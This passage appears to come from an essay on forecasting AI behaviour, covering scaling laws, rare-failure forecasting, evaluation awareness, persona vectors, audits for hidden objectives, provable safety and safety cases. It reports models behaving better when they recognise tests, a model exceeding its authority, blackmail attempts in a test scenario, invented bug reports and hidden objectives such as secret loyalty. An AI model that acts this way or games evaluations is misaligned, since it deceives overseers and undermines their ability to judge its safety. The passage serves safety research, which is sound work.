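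o1 was much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared at first. For example, o1 scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters. The researchers suspected that the tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made some of them harder. They gave o1 lists of words that all began with "i", and it was then clearly better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also wrote more while working on unlikely answers. On the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, it wrote far more than on the common versions, even though its accuracy was nearly the same.

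So text prediction still affected a model that had learned to reason, though less strongly. McCoy and colleagues conclude that a forecaster has to consider every kind of training a system has had. The method therefore gets harder to use as training becomes more varied, and it is harder still for outsiders, because companies often keep the details secret.

An independent test produced a similar result. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) asked GPT-4o to decode English words and nonsense words. With a three-place shift, the second most common version of this cipher in web text after the 13-place shift, it decoded all 25 English texts but only 7 of the 25 nonsense texts. With a nine-place shift, it decoded 17 of the English texts and 8 of the nonsense texts. Musawi and Lu think GPT-4o had memorised how some English words look in code. Such memorisation differs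 from a preference for likely answers, but in both cases the errors depend on what was common in the training text.

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small open models random strings of letters, with no hidden message, and asked which of the 26 possible alphabet shifts had produced them. Nothing in a random string favours any shift, so a model with no preferences would rate them all equally. All the models favoured some shifts over others, and each had its own pattern. A forecaster who knew that a model had learned from human text would expect some preference, but would have to measure that particular model to find out which.

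Stronger models have since replaced all of these, and a system that can run a short program can decode any shift cipher without error. The forecasts apply only where a model still makes mistakes. A model's size also affects which mistakes it makes. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with examples of artificial tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned tasks that were rare in the data. Predicting which rare tasks a future model will master therefore requires knowing how performance changes with size.

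### Predicting loss and predicting abilities

Researchers describe that change with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small models and used to forecast larger ones. The best-established ones forecast the loss, the measure of error that pretraining reduces. A simple version is

loss = E + A / N^α

where N is the number of weights. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate E, A and α from small models. A formula of this kind is called a power law, because the loss depends on N raised to a power.

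Suppose E is 1.7, α is 0.3, and a model with a billion weights has a loss of 2.1, which is 0.4 above the minimum. Multiplying the number of weights by 10 divides this excess by 10^0.3, or about 2.

| Weights | Excess | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct next fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 2.1 | 12% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 1.9 | 15% |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 1.8 | 17% |

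The example uses invented figures and assumes unlimited training data. Fuller versions of the law add a term for the amount of data. Real forecasts of this kind can be very accurate. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

Developers and regulators want to know what a model will be able to do, but they can't tell from a fall in loss from 1.9 to 1.8 whether it will write working code. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called abilities emergent if they are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They concluded that nobody could predict these abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

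Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the sudden jumps were largely a "mirage" produced by the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task requires a ten-digit answer, and the scorer gives credit only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰:

| Accuracy per digit | Accuracy on the whole answer |
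|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a ten-digit answer counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy per digit will seem to have learned almost nothing. If it then improves to 99%, it will seem to have acquired the ability suddenly. The jump in complete answers is real for anyone who needs all ten digits, but a forecaster who records accuracy per digit can see it coming.

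The choice of measure can't explain every jump in performance. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a network can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, whichever measure is used. According to a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), smoother measures remove some jumps but not others. For instance, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can divide into two groups with very different performance.

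Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, including reading comprehension and common-sense questions, to see how often performance followed a simple, predictable curve as the loss fell. It did for 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to reveal a pattern or had no trend.

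Even a good fit may not hold in another laboratory. Results on one set of common-sense questions rose and fell as scale increased in one study but followed a clean curve in another, although the two studies shared some training data. They differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which of two training datasets seemed better.

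The 39% figure comes from a single collection of tasks and models, and Lourie and colleagues think better methods may improve on it. Sometimes a trend was missed because there was too little data. One task seemed to have no trend in a study whose models all had similar losses, but a trend appeared in a study that covered a wider range of losses. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of this research, reports that loss corresponds closely to ability when the training data stay the same, even if the architecture changes. This is encouraging for a developer who enlarges a model without changing its data, but developers usually change both.

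All these forecasts are about how well a model can do something. They don't show whether it will flatter its users or obstruct a shutdown, because two models with the same loss could differ completely in both respects. Developers mostly have to test the finished system to learn about such tendencies.

### From a thousand tests to a hundred thousand uses

A test may involve a thousand requests, while a popular model answers billions. The DeepMind team saw no failures in 1,000 shutdown runs, but this could not rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, and counting failures alone can't do much better. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues got more information from each request by measuring how close the model came to failing.

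They did this with the elicitation probability, the probability that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a request for dangerous instructions in every test and still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering it. Since a language model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text, researchers can work out the probability of a particular harmful answer without waiting for the model to produce it.

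The requests with the highest elicitation probabilities account for much of the danger, so Jones and colleagues forecast how the highest value grows as the number of requests rises. They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

score = −ln(−ln *p*)

Let *n* be the number of requests, and take the score that only one request in *n* exceeds. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, for large *n*, this score lies close to a straight line:

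ln(1/*n*) = *a* × score + *b*

The researchers estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test and then extend the line. In practice, each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies the logarithm of *p* by the same fraction. Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third, so the forecast is that it will keep shrinking by a third:

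| Requests | Exponent | Forecast for the most dangerous request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |

In this example, a developer who saw no failures in 1,000 tests would still have reason to expect at least one of 100,000 requests to cause a failure about once in every 60 attempts.

Harm can also become likely over many requests, even if no single request is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

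Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than a factor of ten. A simpler method that assumed a bell curve had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. Underestimating the danger is the worse mistake for a regulator, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

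The same method worked for tendencies. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. Developers most need a forecast when no prompt in the test sample has made the bad choice more likely than not. In those cases the average error rose to 14 points, only slightly better than the simpler method's 18. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it does when it has real tools.

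The forecasts extended from 1,000 requests to 90,000, but a deployed model may receive billions. Jones and colleagues think the method can forecast further but did not check, because it would have been too expensive. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, whereas real users may find new uses for a model, and attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. A model could also make the forecasts wrong by behaving differently when it recognises a test.

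### Models that recognise tests

Language models are trained on many texts about AI evaluations, and many tests have obvious signs of being artificial, such as a company that doesn't exist or an email that happens to reveal an affair. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. People would do so 92% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

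Suppose that a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it thinks a situation is real and never when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of tests, developers will observe misbehaviour in 0.2% of all tests. If it mistakes 5% of real situations for tests, the rate after release will be 1.9%, more than nine times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would make the developers more confident in the wrong figure. Extending Jones and colleagues' line would not help either, because every point on it would come from tests that the model usually recognises.

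A model can behave differently in tests without any plan to deceive. The conditional personas that Dubiński and colleagues found appeared because a prompt resembled the training data. A model whose developers rewarded good behaviour in artificial scenarios could likewise learn to behave well when a situation looks artificial. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it treats the scenario as a story or a puzzle with no real victims. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to find out how their evaluation was scored, so recognising the evaluation did not make them behave safely.

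One remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary work, as Biyani and colleagues did by inserting shutdown requests into real developers' sessions. Developers can also watch a small release closely before a large one. Neither remedy is complete, because a test that transferred a real person's savings would be convincing but unacceptable, and a small release may not include the rare situation that matters.

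### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026), the model sometimes acted beyond what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

Before the public could use GPT-6.1 Astra, tests showed that it exceeded its authority. OpenAI had reported that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its scope, so anyone who extended that trend would have expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be better still. OpenAI's intentions would have been an equally poor guide, since it did not intend to build a model that exceeded its authority.

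The GPT-4o update passed because none of the evaluations that decided its release measured sycophancy. This time, OpenAI was measuring the tendency that turned out to be a problem, which was agents exceeding their authority. Developers had good reason to worry about that by 2026. The difference suggests that testing works best for faults that developers already know to look for.

A bad test result is also usually more trustworthy than a good one. A model that recognises a test and has release as a goal has a reason to behave well, which makes its results look better than they should. The main exception is a bad result from a scenario that pushes a model into misconduct, as Anthropic's blackmail scenario may have done. Estimating how often GPT-6.1 Astra would have exceeded its authority in ordinary use would require knowing how closely OpenAI's tests resembled that use. A developer can withhold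 a model without such an estimate, but would need one to judge whether a corrected version was safe enough to release.

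## What can be predicted from a system's internal workings and from proof

Developers can examine the activity inside a model, which may reveal a problem that its answers in tests do not. For some systems, they can also prove that a particular bad outcome will never occur.

### Directions that correspond to traits

While a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, just as two numbers can give a point on a sheet of paper. Researchers have found that some traits correspond to directions in this space. For example, when the activations lie further in the "evil" direction, the model's answers tend to be more malicious.

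Chen and colleagues (2025) named these directions persona vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* explains how to compute one for evil:

1. Ask the model the same questions under two instructions, one to be evil and one to be harmless.
2. Have another model score each answer for how well it shows the requested character and whether it makes sense, and discard the answers that score badly.
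3. Average the activations over the remaining evil answers, and separately over the harmless ones.
4. Subtract the harmless average from the evil average.

Suppose there were only two activations, with averages of (5, 2) for the evil answers and (1, −1) for the harmless ones. The persona vector is the difference between them, (4, 3). Its length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives a direction of (0.8, 0.6). To find how far another answer lies in this direction, researchers multiply its first activation by 0.8 and its second by 0.6, and add the results. The total is the answer's projection onto the vector.

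Researchers can also add the vector to the activations while the model is writing. This makes the answers more evil, which shows that the direction influences the model's behaviour. In one open model, a vector computed after 0.22% of pretraining also made the finished assistant's answers more evil. A developer could therefore start looking for a trait long before there is an assistant to test. The effect depends on the layer, however. When Mukherjee and colleagues steered a Qwen model towards unsafe advice in this way, the middle layers worked best and the early and late ones often had little effect.

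### Forecasting a change of character before training

Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to forecast what fine-tuning would do to a model. They projected the answers in the training data onto the vector, and did the same with the answers that the model itself gave to the same requests. With the direction from the example above, the results might be:

| Answers | Average activations | Projection onto "evil" |
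|---|---|---|
| The model's own | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Dataset A | (3, 2) | 3.6 |
| Dataset B | (2, −0.5) | 1.3 |

Dataset A lies 2.2 further in the evil direction than the model's own answers, so training on it should make the model more evil. Dataset B should make almost no difference. The datasets are compared with the model's own answers because training a model on what it would have written anyway changes it very little. Chen and colleagues found that datasets with larger differences generally changed the model's character more.

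A high correlation can make a forecast like this look more useful than it is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) took a reading from a model before fine-tuning it on insecure code, and found a correlation of about 0.8 between the reading and how training later shifted the model's responses to different prompts. But the reading for the insecure code predicted the effects of the harmless, educational version nearly as well, and vice versa. The readings therefore mostly predicted which prompts were easy to shift, and would have told a developer little about which of the two datasets was safe to use.

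Other researchers also forecast behaviour from training data. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) averages the activations a dataset produces and adds the average to the untrained model's activations while it answers test questions, to imitate the effect of training. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict, without looking inside the model, whether training examples will cause broad misalignment. Removing the examples that looked dangerous often reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear in more direct tests of behaviour. The experiments used datasets of 1,000 examples, far fewer than developers use to train a commercial assistant.

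Persona vectors also have limits. The usual method for computing one requires the model to act out the trait, so it fails if the model refuses. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that researchers could sometimes get the missing vector from a related fine-tuned model. A vector may also capture more than the trait it is named after. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) suggests that persona vectors are partly entangled with a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, so changing one can change the other. And researchers must choose a trait before computing its vector, so they will miss any trait they don't think to look for.

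### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditors often have to find a fault without knowing what it is. Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Researchers trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to the weights and training data, and all three found the objective by inspecting the model's internals, searching the training data and conversing with the model. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

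This was encouraging, but it involved only one model, and the successful teams could search its training data. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, from copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They used every combination of two methods for teaching the behaviour and two for training the model not to confess it, which made 56 models.

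The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the auditor could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hold ordinary conversations | 35.5% |
| Also have the model continue plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Also have the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
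| Also write the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Also steer the model towards honesty by changing its activations | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second AI model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the auditor. Without these prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary conversation.

Tools for inspecting or changing the network's internal activity did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. This was partly because the auditor often neglected a tool, couldn't tell useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a good guess. A more capable auditor might do better with the same tools.

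The results also make it hard to interpret an audit that finds no faults. Ordinary conversation exposed a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but excessive deference to users in only 17. A regulator would need to know how often the auditor misses a given kind of fault, and researchers can measure that only for faults they have planted themselves.

### Words that a model is ready to say

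*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that lists words a model is disposed to say, including words it never says. The method does not require anyone to choose a trait in advance.

Gurnee and colleagues call their method the Jacobian lens, and it relies on slopes, as gradient descent does. They calculate how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the model's chance of producing each word, either immediately or later in the text. Suppose a change of 0.1 raises the score for "fake" by 0.3 in one passage and by 0.1 in another. The slopes are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. The researchers average the slopes across a thousand passages to find what a pattern of activity generally leads the model to say. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens's list of words included "halfway" and "done",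 which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

They used the lens on Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario. The list included "leverage" as the model read about the executive's affair, and "threat" and "survival" when it read about its own shutdown. The words "fake" and "fictional" also appeared. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for 28 words and parts of words connected with testing and pretence, such as "fake" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model described the situation as a test in its written reasoning fell from 71% to 3%. The model now attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%), so recognising the test had been one reason for its good behaviour. In the other 167 runs it still declined, usually on the ground that blackmail is wrong. The 7% is not a forecast for ordinary use, because removing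 the directions may have affected more than the model's recognition of tests.

The experiment also shows that the lens can't predict actions by itself, because a model can consider an option without choosing it. In the original set-up, words like "leverage" and "threatening" were on the list, but the model never attempted blackmail.

The lens may be more useful for monitoring a model at work. In one session, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and began to invent one. The word "panic" appeared on the lens's list when the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before the model had written any word suggesting deception. An automatic monitor might have stopped the model at that point, but this would not have helped anyone decide whether to release it.

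Gurnee and colleagues also correctly predicted that if a model reasons with words it might say later, teaching it what to say about its conduct would affect the conduct itself. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even in conversations that nobody interrupted, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the model's internal directions for words such as "honest" and "integrity".

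They acknowledge that the lens gives an incomplete picture. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single fragment of text in the model's vocabulary, and a model can do much routine processing that never appears on the list. Bad behaviour that had become automatic might not appear either.

### Systems built to be provable

Inspection provides evidence only about situations that somebody has run through the network, while a proof can cover every possible situation. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want engineers to build AI systems about which such proofs are possible. Their approach has three components:

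- A **world model**, like the one in LeCun's design, describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right. It may instead provide an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

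For example, an AI might control a pump that fills a water tank. The safety specification is that the tank must never hold more than 100 litres. According to the world model, the pump adds at most 5 litres a minute and nothing else adds water. The engineers install a simple switch that checks the level at the start of each minute and keeps the pump off for that minute if the tank holds more than 95 litres.

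To prove this, suppose the tank holds no more than 100 litres at the start of some minute. If it holds 95 or less, a minute of pumping can bring it to 100 at most. If it holds more than 95, the pump stays off and the level can't rise. Either way, the tank still holds no more than 100 litres when the next minute begins, so the same reasoning applies to that minute and every later one.

This proof doesn't depend on how the AI decides when to pump. It holds even if the AI is a neural network that nobody understands, or one that recognises tests and aims to flood the building. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise apply their guarantee to a whole system, which consists of an AI and the software and hardware around it.

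They doubt that testing could ever give the same confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. But bridge engineers have to predict loads and stresses, which physics describes well. An AGI's engineers would also have to predict its effects on people and institutions, which no theory describes nearly as well.

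### How good the model of the world has to be

The most obvious objection is that a proof guarantees its conclusion only if its world model is accurate. The proof about the tank contains no mistake, but it applies only to a tank with an accurate gauge and no rain. The tank will overflow if rain gets in. It will also overflow if the gauge reads 3 litres too low, because a tank holding 98 litres will then appear to hold 95, and another minute of pumping will bring it to 103.

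Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They require the world model to cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. In the tank example, the engineers could assume that the gauge may be wrong by up to 3 litres and have the switch stop the pump whenever the reading is above 92. The pump would then run only when the tank actually held 95 litres or less, and the proof would work again. This solution requires a known limit on the error, and nobody can set a similar limit on how a million readers will react to an AI's advice.

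*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the approach, argues that the approach deserves serious investment, but does not claim that it is sure to succeed or that it would deal with every risk from AI. Other defenders note that engineers already get useful guarantees for encryption and aircraft controllers without a complete model of the world. They add that a system could switch to a safe mode when it detects signs that its world model is wrong.

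A critic who commented on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that anyone could specify and verify useful safety properties for such systems. The critic supported monitoring but thought it would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. This is mistaken, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and monitoring checks whether it is. A rain sensor would be a sensible addition to the tank, even though the proof is valid. The doubt about specifying useful properties is harder to answer, because "do not manipulate anybody" is more difficult to write in mathematics than "no more than 100 litres".

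Since 2024, researchers have mostly worked on components of this approach. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods for learning a world model while measuring its error, and for improving an agent's behaviour without losing a safety guarantee. A complete system that learns a model of its surroundings and verifies its own behaviour is still presented there as a vision for the future. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that a system can be unsafe even when its world model predicts accurately, because errors may also enter through the system's observations, planning or later updates. No general-purpose AI has the kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues describe.

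### Why no procedure can check every program

Some critics make the stronger claim that it is mathematically impossible to prove advanced AI safe. They usually start with a result Alan Turing published in 1936. Turing considered whether a checker could examine any computer program and always determine correctly whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

Suppose somebody had such a checker. They could write a program that applies the checker to its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program runs for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run for ever. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no checker can be right about every program. Problems that no procedure can solve in every case are called undecidable.

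Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any property that concerns what a program does, rather than how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2021, apply this reasoning to harm. Their argument is also a proof by contradiction:

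1. Assume that a checker can always tell whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program, and write a new one that first runs it in isolation, where it can't hurt anybody, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if the original one stops, since otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
4. The harm checker could therefore tell us whether any program stops, which Turing proved to be impossible.

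The argument is sound, but it applies to a checker that must be right about every program. An engineer only needs to check one program, and can write it to be easy to check. For example, the rule that controls the tank's switch is a program, and a few sentences were enough to prove that it keeps the water below the limit.

An undecidable problem can still have provable answers in particular cases, as Alfonseca and colleagues' own example of a hard problem shows. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. No procedure can identify every busy beaver, and in 2016 nobody knew whether the best candidate with five internal states, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was one. An online collaboration proved in 2024 that it was.

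A checker can also avoid the contradiction if it is allowed to answer "don't know". A regulator could approve only systems that come with a valid proof, though this would mean rejecting some safe ones. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but they point out that engineers could build provably aligned systems by combining operations already proved to be aligned. They therefore want alignment built into a system's architecture instead of added to a finished model.

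Alfonseca and colleagues reply that verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligence would be able to run any program and would take in the state of the whole world, and they think it could not help with epidemics or poverty under such restrictions. But restricting what a system can do to the outside world may be enough to make it safe, even if the computation inside it is unrestricted. The switch would still prevent a flood if a computer that could run any program were connected only to the pump. Alfonseca and colleagues are right that this kind of safety makes a system less useful. A superintelligence connected only to a water pump could do little, and its operators would have to include each additional power they gave it in the world model.

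For today's language models, the number of possible prompts is a bigger obstacle than undecidability. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each fragment of text, so it always finishes the fragment. In principle, someone could check its response to every prompt up to a certain length. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of only ten fragments, far more than any computer could check.

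### Predicting moves and ruling out outcomes

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) makes the broader claim that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than people, even if they know its final goals. The proof generalises the reason a weak chess player can't foresee all of Kasparov's moves. Anyone who could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence would be just as intelligent as it, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

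This argument has the same limitation as Alfonseca and colleagues', because it rules out predicting all of a system's decisions but not some of them. A beginner can't play like a grandmaster, but she can predict that the grandmaster will take an undefended queen or deliver checkmate when it is one move away. Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts can do better than chance, and that people can often foresee an outcome without foreseeing the moves that lead to it.

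Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will make completely safe AI impossible forever. This doesn't follow, because people can sometimes rule out an outcome without predicting a system's individual actions. A programmer who passes every move of a chess program through a routine that rejects illegal moves can prove that the program will never play one, even if the programmer is too poor a player to predict any of its moves. The proof about the tank likewise does not show when the AI will run the pump.

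Yampolskiy's conclusion is more plausible for an AGI with wide access to the world, but for a different reason. People can rule out only the outcomes they have thought of and described, and a more intelligent system may find a way to cause harm that the specification omits or the world model treats as impossible. This risk depends on how many ways the system can affect the world, which its designers can partly control.

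### Safety cases

Developers will rarely be able to prove everything a regulator wants to know, so they need a way to combine proofs with weaker evidence. Engineers in safety-critical industries do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and examines how this method could apply to the most advanced AI.

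Suppose that a developer wants to release an agent that repairs customers' software, and claims that it will almost never change anything outside the project it is working on. The safety case might include three pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A proof about the agent's isolated workspace | The agent can't change files on other machines directly | The world model describes the workspace correctly |
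| Tests on realistic repairs | The agent tries to exceed its authority in one job out of 1,000 | The agent behaves in tests as it does at work |
| A monitor that reads the agent's internal activity | The monitor misses only one attempt in 100 | Real attempts resemble those used to test the monitor |

The proof does not cover every kind of harm. For example, the agent might write code that causes damage when the customer runs it elsewhere. For harm of this kind, the developer has to rely on the tests and the monitor. If the monitor is equally likely to miss any attempt, harmful attempts will get past it in 1/1,000 × 1/100 of jobs, or one in 100,000. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same multiplication for backup components that fail independently. But if the agent mostly makes the kinds of attempt that the monitor can't detect, the rate could be close to one in 1,000. The developer therefore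 has to justify treating the two figures as independent, and a regulator can challenge that justification without rejecting the rest of the case.

The definition limits a safety case to "a given context". If a customer later gives the agent internet access, the proof about its workspace no longer covers everything the agent can reach, and the tests no longer represent its work. The developer would then need a new safety case, even though the network's weights had not changed.
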